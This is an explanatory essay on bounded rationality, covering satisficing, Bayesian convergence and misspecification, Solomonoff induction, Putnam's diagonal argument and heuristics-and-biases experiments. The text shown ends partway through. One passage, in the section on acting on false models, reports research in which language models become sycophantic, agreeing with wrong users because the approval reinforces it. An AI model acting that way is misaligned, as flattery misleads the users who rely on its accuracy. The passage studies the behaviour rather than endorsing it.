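# Whether bounded reasoners who use heuristics can have reliable beliefs about a world they cannot fully model

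## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A bounded reasoner is a person, animal or machine that forms beliefs with limited time, memory, data and computing power. Every real reasoner is bounded, and the world holds more detail than it can represent. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have long asked whether beliefs formed under these limits can be reliable, especially when they come from heuristics. Heuristics are rules for judging or deciding that ignore some available information or skip some possible computation. The question belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and to the theory of rationality.

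On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew had to judge whether the plane could glide to a runway. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) recounts co-pilot Jeffrey Skiles's explanation that they judged this by looking through the windshield rather than by calculating. A point that the plane cannot reach rises in the windshield, and a point that it will overfly sinks. The airport was rising, so the crew landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

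The rule works because, in a steady glide, the spot toward which the plane is descending stays still in the pilot's view, while everything beyond it drifts up and everything short of it drifts down. Weight, drag and wind all affect where that spot is, so a pilot who watches the drift sees their combined effect without estimating any of them. But the rule depends on the glide staying steady. If the plane still has to turn, or the wind is different lower down, the present glide is a poor guide to the rest of the flight.

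The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, had pilots refly the emergency in simulators that April. In eight of 15 usable runs, the pilot turned toward an airport immediately and landed. But those pilots knew what was coming. Investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to grasp the failure and choose a course, and that landing failed. So the crew was probably right that the airport was out of reach by the time they could act, though one run is weak evidence. Even if they were right, it could have been luck. The windshield rule's reliability depends on how it performs across many glides, which the simulations did not measure.

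Some heuristics produce no belief at all. A baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by running at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze to the ball constant. Gigerenzer and Gray (2017), in *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines*, point out that the player doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The player doesn't need to predict where the ball will land either. In experiments that Gigerenzer reviews, even experienced players had difficulty estimating the landing point but still caught the ball. The outfielder ends up in the right place without reaching a conclusion that could be true or false, as the crew of Flight 1549 did. Inferring anything about the player's beliefs from that kind of success takes further argument.

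### Simon's organism and its surroundings

The modern discussion starts in 1955, when the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory. Economic man faces a set of actions *A*. Each action *a* may lead to any outcome *s* in a set *S<sub>a</sub>*, with probability *P<sub>a</sub>(s)*, and each outcome has a value *V(s)*. He picks the action with the highest expected value:

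$$\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s \in S_a} V(s)\,P_a(s)$$

Simon objected that people rarely have what each symbol stands for. To apply the formula, a person must be able to specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". They must also rank all the outcomes and assign a probability to each. He saw no evidence that anyone performs, or could perform, these computations in a choice of any complexity.

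Simon replaced economic man with an organism that considers only some of the actions open to it and sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. It searches until an option reaches the level it aspires to, then stops, which Simon called satisficing. For example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that meets it, without having to estimate what further searching would cost or bring in.

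Simon used chess to measure how much search his procedure avoids. A player following it looks for positions that are clearly won, picks a move that might lead to one, and then checks the opponent's replies. A middle-game position has about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next eight moves by each side. Simon tried the procedure on two such positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions tested by the method's inventor are a small sample, but the difference is very large. Simon also saw that this reduction depends on a fact about chess, which is that enough of the positions that are really won also *look* won to the player. The procedure would fail in a game where won positions looked like any others.

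Simon took up that dependence in a 1956 sequel. In a passage quoted in *Heuristics to Improve Human Factors Performance in Aviation* (Tuccio, 2011), he describes an organism with "neither the senses nor the wits" to find an optimal path, which needs only a path that meets each of its needs to some specified level. Simon compared the general idea to a pair of scissors. *A double-edged metaphor* (Petracca) explains that one blade stands for the agent's cognitive limits and the other for the structure of the tasks it faces. Explaining the agent's behavior requires studying both, just as explaining how scissors cut requires studying both blades. In the cockpit, one blade is a crew with a good view and only seconds to act, and the other is the geometry of gliding.

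Researchers who build on Simon's work disagree about what he was proposing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, many economists treat a bounded agent as a maximiser once the costs of searching and thinking are counted. Gigerenzer objects that Simon did not mean this, and the 1955 paper supports him at least in part, since satisficing was supposed to free the chooser from working out those costs. Petracca finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's own writings. One combines the mind and the environment, and the other two each emphasise one of them.

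In this report, an environment is the process that produces a reasoner's observations and the results of its actions. It can include features of the reasoner itself. Simon pointed out that an organism's top running speed, or a limit on its computing capacity, can be a fixed condition of its problem, just as the weather can.

### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage addressed the same difficulty from within the ideal theory. In 1954 he published one of the best-known sets of axioms for Bayesian decision theory, under which people should weigh consequences by their own probabilities and revise those probabilities by rule as evidence arrives. But he restricted the theory to what he called small worlds, where someone has listed every possible state and consequence in advance. A lottery is the standard example, because the tickets and prizes are all known before the draw.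 In a large world there is no such list. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to carry the theory to its logical extreme there, and gave playing chess and planning a picnic as examples.

The two examples are impossible to model fully for different reasons. The rules of chess determine which positions can arise, but there are far too many to go through. A picnic has no rules that determine what can happen, so the host can list rain, wasps and a late guest and still not think of the road to the park being closed for a bicycle race.

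Most important decisions resemble the picnic. Choosing a career, treating a patient and running a business all involve other people, who think of new things to do, and a future whose possibilities nobody has listed. A reasoner can always reduce a large world to a small one by leaving things out, and in practice everyone does. But Savage acknowledged that a more detailed model of the same situation may favour a different choice.

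### Three shortages

People who speak of "limited information" or "limited rationality" often conflate three problems that need quite different remedies: too little data, too little computation, and possibilities the reasoner hasn't considered.

The most familiar reason a reasoner cannot fully model the world is too little data. In the NTSB's simulations, pilots tried twice to reach Teterboro airport in New Jersey after an immediate turn, and landed once. The probability of one landing in two attempts is 0.42 whether the true chance of success is 30% or 70%. No amount of thought will distinguish these two possibilities, but a few dozen more runs would do it easily.

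A reasoner with too little computation has all the information it needs but cannot work out what follows from it. Savage's example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes the digit, so there is nothing to observe. A person who followed the theory exactly would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Time pressure has the same effect. The crew of Flight 1549 finished only nine of the 15 steps in the first part of the emergency checklist and none of the other two parts, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident.

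The checklist illustrates missing possibilities. Airbus had designed it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, because planes spend most of their time high up. Flight 1549 never got above about 3,060 feet. Airbus told the NTSB that it had not considered developing a version for low altitude. Better statistics on failures at cruising height or a faster computer would not have produced one. This is a mild case, since any engineer could have imagined a failure at low altitude if somebody had asked. The extreme case is unawareness, where a possibility has never crossed the reasoner's mind. That differs from thinking it unlikely, because a reasoner that thinks something unlikely has given it a probability that evidence can raise.

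Theorists describe this last shortage with three terms. A *hypothesis space* is the set of possible descriptions of the environment that a reasoner can consider. *Realizability* is the assumption that this set includes the true description. *Misspecification* occurs when that assumption fails and every hypothesis in the set is false. One shortage can also worsen another. A reasoner short of computing power will often keep its hypothesis space small enough to search, and may leave out the true description as a result.

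### What "reliable" could mean

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute survey of problems in the theory of agents, lists what can go wrong for a Bayesian without realizability. Its probabilities may not match frequencies, and its beliefs may oscillate forever. Both happen to a reasoner that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the reasoner keeps swinging between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

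Whether this reasoner is reliable depends on which of four things the word means.

- **A high share of true beliefs** means that most of what the reasoner believes is so. It can do well here in spite of its false hypotheses: it is about 97% sure that the next ten tosses will include both a head and a tail, and they almost always do.
- **Calibration** means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The reasoner fails, because when it puts heads at 70%, heads comes up half the time.
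- **Low regret** means doing little worse than a stated standard of comparison. If the standard is the better of its own two hypotheses, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the reasoner never falls behind by more than about 0.69 in total, however long the game lasts.
- **Convergence to the truth** means that beliefs eventually settle on the right answer, which this reasoner never does.

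The same reasoner, with the same coin, therefore passes on two measures and fails on two. It passes on regret only because the standard is so low. It would fall further and further behind someone who said 50% every time.

### Why an agent cannot store the world it lives in

A reasoner can consider more than two hypotheses about a coin, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment cannot straightforwardly escape misspecification by enlarging its hypothesis space. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Alexei's head is bigger than the game, so he can hold an exact copy of it, or of every game he might be playing, and rule out the ones that his observations contradict. A fully detailed model of Emmy's world would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy. That model would be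 as big as she is, leaving no room in her head for the rest of the world.

Self-reference makes the problem harder, because a reasoner is part of the world and its beliefs can change the things they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road, while the builders plan to look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Any map the builders see will be wrong, no matter how much paper the mapmaker has.

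The argument excludes a full and detailed copy, but Demski and Garrabrant allow that a short description could still happen to be true. Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, yet be able to infer only roughly what follows from them. The truth would then be in her hypothesis space, but she would face a much larger version of Savage's problem with the digit of π. This is still a problem for a standard Bayesian, who is supposed to know all the consequences of every hypothesis and needs them to tell which hypothesis an observation favours. The argument also does not show that Emmy must be wrong about any particular thing. For example, a pilot does not need a model of their own brain to decide whether a runway is in reach.

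### The competing answers

A bounded reasoner must leave things out of its model of the world, and the dispute is over what it can still reliably believe. Bayesians say it should spread its probabilities over a hypothesis space wide enough to contain the truth, or something close to it, and update them on the evidence. Gigerenzer and others in the ecological tradition would replace the full model with simple rules that suit their surroundings, such as take-the-best, which chooses between two options by the single most telling difference between them, or tallying, which counts the reasons on each side. Complexity theorists object that finding out which rule suits which surroundings may take more computing than any reasoner can do. Learning theorists set a weaker standard than truth and prove that a reasoner can do nearly as well as the best method in a given set. Some of them work with hypotheses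 that describe only part of the environment. Sceptics doubt that any of these approaches protects against a possibility that nobody has thought of.

Some of the disagreement is about standards. A learning theorist can be satisfied with the coin-watcher's low regret, while a Bayesian who wants convergence considers the same record a failure. The rest is about facts, and two factual questions matter most. The first is how well simple rules predict new cases compared with fuller models. The second is whether an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its world, even if nobody put one there.

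## The Bayesian case for a hypothesis space that contains the truth

The Bayesian answer offers the strongest guarantee of the competing answers. A reasoner who starts with a hypothesis space wide enough to contain the truth will eventually predict about as well as someone who knows the truth, and a formula bounds how much error it can make along the way.

Bayesians require the reasoner's probabilities to be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance breaks the axioms. That person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. The reasoner must also learn by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add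 up to one. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

Coherence alone does not guarantee accurate beliefs about the world. The coin-watcher was perfectly coherent but could not arrive at the truth, because both hypotheses under consideration were false.

### Why a little belief in the truth is enough

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out the argument for a reasoner with a list of hypotheses, where each hypothesis ν has a prior probability *w<sub>ν</sub>* above zero. The reasoner predicts with a weighted average of them all, called a mixture:

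$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

Here ν(*x*) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to a sequence of observations *x*. If the true environment μ is on the list, the sum includes its term, so ξ(*x*) is at least *w<sub>μ</sub>*μ(*x*).

Suppose the true environment is deterministic. It gives probability 1 to what actually happens, so the reasoner's probability for the whole sequence never falls below *w<sub>μ</sub>*. That probability is the product of the probabilities the reasoner gave to each observation in turn. Every surprise makes the product smaller, but it can't fall below *w<sub>μ</sub>*, so the reasoner's total surprise is limited. Summed over all steps, the probability it gives to wrong predictions is at most ln(1/*w<sub>μ</sub>*). If the reasoner initially gives the truth a probability of one in a million, this limit is about 13.8.

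A similar limit holds when the environment involves chance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[h_t] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The quantity *h<sub>t</sub>* is the squared Hellinger distance between the reasoner's probabilities for the next observation and the true ones. It sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, so it is zero only when they match. An infinite sum of these distances can be finite only if they shrink toward zero, so the reasoner's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

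Good predictions lead to good decisions. Suppose a reasoner loses at most one point per mistake, and someone who knew the truth would still expect to lose 10,000 points over some long period through bad luck. By Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on losses, a reasoner who initially gave the truth a one-in-a-million probability would expect to lose at most about 11,080 points over the same period.

These results require the true environment to be on the list with a prior above zero. They also limit only the total error, not when the errors occur. An environment can behave simply for years and then change, and the reasoner may make most of its mistakes after the change. The reasoner doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis, since any hypothesis that makes the same predictions works equally well.

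### Solomonoff's prior over all programs

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that would include every environment a computer could simulate. He needed a prior for it, and used the length of computer programs. Let *K*(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes hypothesis ν. Its prior is then

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each extra bit of complexity halves the prior. Simple hypotheses start ahead, but none starts at zero. There is another way to arrive at essentially the same predictions. Feed a general-purpose computer a random string of bits as its program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the observations so far. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones, which gives the same preference for simplicity.

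Solomonoff proved that, with this prior, the total expected squared error of the predictions is less than *K*(μ) ln 2 plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. For an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a complicated image, a million bits long, that repeats forever. The bound starts in the hundreds of thousands, but after the reasoner has seen the image once, the bound on its remaining error is tiny, because a program that repeats what came before is very short.

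An ordinary Bayesian has no rule for assigning a probability to a hypothesis that was not on the original list. Solomonoff's reasoner avoids this problem because its list includes every computable hypothesis from the beginning. Even in an environment that no computer could simulate exactly, Solomonoff's method predicts nearly as well as any computable method whose total error stays small.

This is about as strong as an answer to the whole question could be, but nobody can use it, because no program can compute Solomonoff's probabilities. A program can approximate them from below, but it cannot determine how close it has come. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this and treat the method as a "gold standard". They compare it to perfect chess, which is infeasible to compute, but which programs approximate very well with a limited search and rules of thumb.

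### Heuristics as cheap approximations

On this view, a heuristic is reliable when it comes close to what full Bayesian inference would have concluded, at a price the reasoner can afford. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths have turned the idea into a research method. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic *h\** for a given brain as the one that maximises

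$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

where *u* is the value of the judgment or decision that the heuristic produces, and the cost is what the same time and mental effort would have earned elsewhere. Only heuristics that the brain can actually run are candidates.

A researcher first describes a problem and its ideal solution, then lists the mental operations people might use and how much effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which procedure makes the best trade-off between solution quality and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

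One success is an explanation of probability matching. If one button pays off 70% of the time and another pays off the other 30%, people often press the better one about 70% of the time. They win 58% of rounds this way, but would win 70% if they always pressed the better button. Lieder and Griffiths report an explanation by the psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues. A person who imagines the outcome once and acts on it will match probabilities. Vul's team calculated that imagining the outcome once earns the most per minute if the action takes at most three times as long as the imagining. Higher stakes justify imagining it more times, and in experiments people move toward always choosing the better option as the money increases.

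Lieder and Griffiths think that people usually already have a good heuristic from evolution, childhood development and learning, so they do not have to solve the formula in their heads. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent.

But the formula requires knowing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths admit this, and offer a second version that averages over the environments a person might be in, given the evidence from experience and evolution. Computing that average requires a probability for each possible environment, so the second version still assumes realizability, in this case that the true environment is among those considered.

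The psychologist Isaac Davis raises another objection in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. He argues that researchers in this tradition usually start from the Bayesian solution and look for a way to approximate it that takes less computing, often by drawing a few random samples. But for many problems, even a rough approximation takes too much computing, and sometimes a heuristic that isn't Bayesian at all does better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. Lieder and Griffiths's formula permits this, because it scores heuristics by their results and not by their resemblance to Bayesian inference. So although some simple rules are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, resource-rational analysis does not show that heuristics can be reliable *only* as approximations to it.

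### What a Bayesian learns when every hypothesis is false

Applied statisticians almost never believe that their hypotheses include the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot correct misspecification. In a 1966 theorem that others have since extended, Robert Berk showed that, under certain technical conditions, belief instead concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

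For a true distribution *P* and a hypothesis *Q*, this divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

For each possible outcome *y*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability the hypothesis gives. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability of its outcome. The divergence is zero only when the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability.

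Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses, a 30% chance of heads and an 80% chance, with even odds between them. The divergence from the truth is about 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis, so Berk's theorem predicts that the reasoner will settle on 80%. Each head adds ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.981, to the log-odds for 80%, and each tail subtracts ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.253. The expected change per toss is therefore

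$$0.6 \times 0.981 - 0.4 \times 1.253 \approx 0.087$$

which is also the difference between the two divergences. After 100 tosses, the expected log-odds are about 8.7, which corresponds to odds of about 6,000 to 1 for a false hypothesis.

That result assumes exactly 60 of the 100 tosses land heads, but real runs vary a lot. With 56 heads or fewer, the odds favour the 30% hypothesis instead, and this happens in about 24% of runs. If the coin really had an 80% chance of heads, it would happen less than once in a million runs. So misspecification leads the reasoner to a false hypothesis and also makes the reasoner much more likely to be confident in the worse of two false hypotheses along the way. The fair coin with hypotheses of 30% and 70% was the extreme case, since both were equally far from the truth and the reasoner never settled.

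Once its beliefs have settled, the reasoner with the 60% coin will give a probability of 80% before every toss. Like the watcher of the fair coin, it is badly calibrated but has low regret relative to its own two hypotheses. On the logarithmic score, it scores about 0.105 worse per toss than someone who knows the true chance.

The closest hypothesis in this sense may also be the wrong one for a given purpose. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the two hypotheses are 70% and 99.9%. Belief concentrates on 70%, because Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalises the other hypothesis for giving tails a probability of only 0.1% when it comes up one time in ten. But someone who only had to guess the number of heads in the next 100 tosses would do better with 99.9%, which is off by about 10 on average rather than 20. Jewson reviews methods that let a statistician replace the logarithmic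 score with one that suits the purpose, and the "best" hypothesis may differ with each score.

### A regression that more data makes worse

Bayesian inference can go badly wrong even when the closest hypothesis is excellent, so Berk's theorem is less reassuring than it may seem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built such a case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

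In the simplest version, a computer tosses a fair coin to generate each data point. On heads, it picks a random *x* between −1 and 1 and sets *y* to zero plus some noise. On tails, it records the point (0, 0) with no noise. The best prediction of *y* is therefore zero for every *x*, which is a flat line. The Bayesian reasoner considers polynomial curves up to degree 50 and gives the flat line a substantial prior probability. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise is the same size everywhere.

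With 100 data points, the reasoner's average curve wiggled to fit the noise and predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used many separate predictors instead of polynomials, the reasoner's belief shifted to increasingly complicated models as data came in. It eventually recovered with 50 predictors, but recovery took much longer with 100 predictors. When the assumption about noise was true, the same method did very well, and the extra predictors did no harm.

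The points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the right line, cause the damage. No single hypothesis allows for noise that changes with *x*, but a mixture of hypotheses can approximate it. Complicated curves that fit the data closely leave little noise, which matches the exact points, and the disagreement among the curves adds the spread needed elsewhere. The mixture therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the flat line, even though its average curve predicts *y* less accurately.

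Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior} \;\propto\; \text{prior} \times (\text{probability of the data})^{\eta}$$

A learning rate of η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the reasoner ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of rates and keeps the one that would have best predicted the past data, with each point predicted from those before it. The main version scores hypotheses individually, so a mixture gets no credit for predictions that none of its members could make alone. On the polynomial data, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it usually did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

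The reasoner could not find the right learning rate by Bayesian means. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried a standard Bayesian method for choosing the rate, it failed as badly as ordinary Bayes. They also concede that their example was "evilly chosen" and that whether real data cause the same trouble still needs study. A slower rate also cannot add a missing hypothesis. At half the learning rate, the reasoner with the 60% coin reaches odds of about 79 to 1 after 100 tosses instead of 6,000 to 1, but still eventually becomes certain of the same falsehood.

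### When acting on a false model produces evidence for it

The coins and regressions produced the same data whatever the reasoner believed. Someone who acts on their beliefs affects what they see next. In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended Berk's result to this situation with the idea of a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An action *a* is an equilibrium if it is the best choice for someone who believes the hypotheses in

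$$\Theta^*(a) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; D\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,a)\big)$$

where *Q*(·|*a*) gives the true probabilities of what follows the action, and *Q<sub>θ</sub>*(·|*a*) gives the probabilities under hypothesis θ. In other words, the action generates data, the reasoner adopts whatever hypothesis fits those data best, and that hypothesis recommends the same action again.

Suppose a shop owner can charge $2 or $5 for an item that costs nothing to supply. The owner believes that average daily sales are 100 minus some number *b* for every dollar of the price, and wants to learn *b*. In fact the shop sells 40 a day at $2 and 30 a day at $5, which no single value of *b* can explain. At $2, sales of 40 imply that *b* is 30, so the owner concludes that nobody would buy at $5. The price therefore stays at $2 and brings in $80 a day, when $5 would bring in $150. Each day's sales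 match the owner's prediction, which reinforces the belief that *b* is 30 and leaves the mistake about sales at $5 uncorrected.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. One of their examples is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong. They assume the model cannot distinguish a user's approval from accuracy. When agreeing wins approval, the model treats this as evidence that agreeing was correct, so it agrees again. Depending on the rewards, their mathematical agent either settles into sycophancy or keeps switching between sycophancy and honesty. They also tested six families of language models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found safe behaviour only within limited ranges of reward settings, as the theory predicted.

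The proofs apply to an agent that adopts the best-fitting hypothesis and then acts optimally on it. A language model may not work that way. The experiments show behaviour that fits the theory, but a model could behave the same way without having any such beliefs about approval and accuracy.

### Checking the model from outside

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good applied Bayesians already know how to deal with false models. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given with one another, so it can never show that they are all bad. A statistician therefore has to test the model by other means, such as simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look similar. If they don't, the statistician changes the model. Gelman and Shalizi saw this as closer to trying to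 refute a scientific theory than to updating a probability.

The test easily catches the false belief about the 60% coin. A coin with an 80% chance of heads should produce about 80 heads in 100 tosses, give or take 4, and 60 heads falls short by five times that margin. The test would also catch Grünwald and van Ommen's problem, since a model with the same noise everywhere would almost never generate half its points at exactly (0, 0).

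But the test would not help the shop owner, whose model fits every sale the shop has made. The owner could find the error only by charging $5 for a while, which looks like a waste of money to someone who believes the model. A statistician also has to choose which features of the data to compare and, if the model fails the check, which new model to try, since the failure doesn't identify one. Those choices depend on experience and rules of thumb. If Gelman and Shalizi are right, Bayesian inference depends on heuristics to find and correct errors in its models, at least as much as heuristics depend on it for their justification.

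### Why no computable list can be complete

A committed Bayesian can reply that a reasoner needs checks only because its list of hypotheses is too short, and that it should get as close as possible to Solomonoff's list. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that there is a limit to how close any real reasoner can come.

For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives probabilities for the next digit, we can build a string that it predicts badly. At each step, we run the program on the string so far and write down the digit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. The program then never gives more than a 50% chance to the digit that comes next. Yet the string follows a definite rule, so another program could predict it perfectly. This is called a diagonal argument, after a similar construction in the theory of infinite sets.

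If the reasoner had given this string a prior of one in a million, the convergence result would limit its total error to 13.8. But its error is at least 0.5 on every digit, so the total would pass that limit by the 28th digit. The same contradiction follows for any prior above zero, so every Bayesian reasoner that a computer can run must leave out at least one computable environment. Adding that environment produces a new reasoner, which another string defeats in the same way. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

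Someone who can predict a reasoner may act to make its beliefs false, as road builders could by looking at the reasoner's map before deciding where to build. This worry is more remote in weather forecasting, because the weather does not react to forecasts. Some learning theorists address the problem by using hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

Putnam also set two conditions for a satisfactory theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible to anyone who wants to use them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and the second to require a prior that a computer can calculate. They prove that no prior can satisfy both conditions while respecting logic in the usual way.

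They begin with priors that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So they require probability 1 only for statements that follow from the standard axioms for whole numbers. No computer can calculate a prior like this either. If one could, it could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far kept a probability above zero. This would produce a complete and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computer can produce one.

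There is a prior that a computer can calculate in the limit, meaning that it produces a series of guesses that eventually approach the right probability. But no one can ever tell how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice.

Their result rules out only a computable prior that already respects every proof in arithmetic, which is a far more demanding version of expecting someone to know a remote digit of π. Computable priors over narrower questions, such as the bias of a coin, are still possible. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that a reasoner that has learned both A and "A implies B" should accept B but need not know in advance everything that can be proved. They do not yet know how to define a computable prior that learns logic in this way.

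## The ecological case for simple rules that fit their environment

A Bayesian reasoner needs a list of hypotheses that contains the truth, or comes close to it, and no reasoner that a computer can run has a complete list. Psychologists in the ecological tradition think a simple rule can give reliable answers because it fits its environment, even if the person using it has no model of that environment.

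They developed this view partly in response to many experiments, begun by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, that seemed to show that heuristics cause people to make systematic errors.

### Linda and the cab

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% of the undergraduates chose the second option. That option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

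Expertise did little to prevent this error. When physicians ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a heuristic they called representativeness. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, so people judge the first to be more probable.

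Another of their problems, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city where it happened, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies cabs of either colour correctly 80% of the time in similar light. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cab was Blue is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

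Several hundred people answered versions of this problem, and the typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores how few cabs are Blue. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, and it could do real harm in medicine. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite a report that 95 out of 100 physicians put a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the figures in the problem implied 7.8%.

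Tversky and Kahneman concluded that judgmental heuristics produce predictable biases. They also acknowledged that they had designed their problems to elicit errors, so the high error rates do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

### The same problems in natural frequencies

Gigerenzer (1996) argued in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that the Linda problem has more than one sensible answer. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible. Someone who reads "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may also take the shorter description to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Some statisticians think probability applies only to repeated events, and on that view the conjunction rule does not apply to Linda's job.

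These readings probably explain some of the answers, but they don't explain the results when people chose between bets and didn't have to interpret the word "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which description of Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, although that bet can win only if a bet on "bank teller" would also win. In another experiment, students could win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Among those playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without its first green, although the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does.

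Gigerenzer had better evidence for his other reply, that the experimenters had presented the numbers in an unhelpful form. He and Hoffrage restated problems of this kind in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might come across them. In the cab problem, 15 of every 100 cabs are Blue, and the witness calls 12 of those Blue. The other 85 are Green, but the witness calls 17 of them Blue. So the witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 of those times, or 41%.

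Sixty students worked on 15 such problems, each in two versions. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the student's written working fitted Bayes' rule. In the standard version, 16% of answers passed when the students saw probabilities and 46% when they saw natural frequencies. Physicians also gave the Bayesian answer 46% of the time when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) presented diagnostic problems in frequencies. In one study of the Linda problem cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, asking which description was more frequent, instead of more probable, reduced the conjunction fallacy from 77% to 27%.

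Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation. Humans and other animals learned about the world one case at a time long before anyone invented percentages, so an evolved ability to reason from evidence would work on counts.

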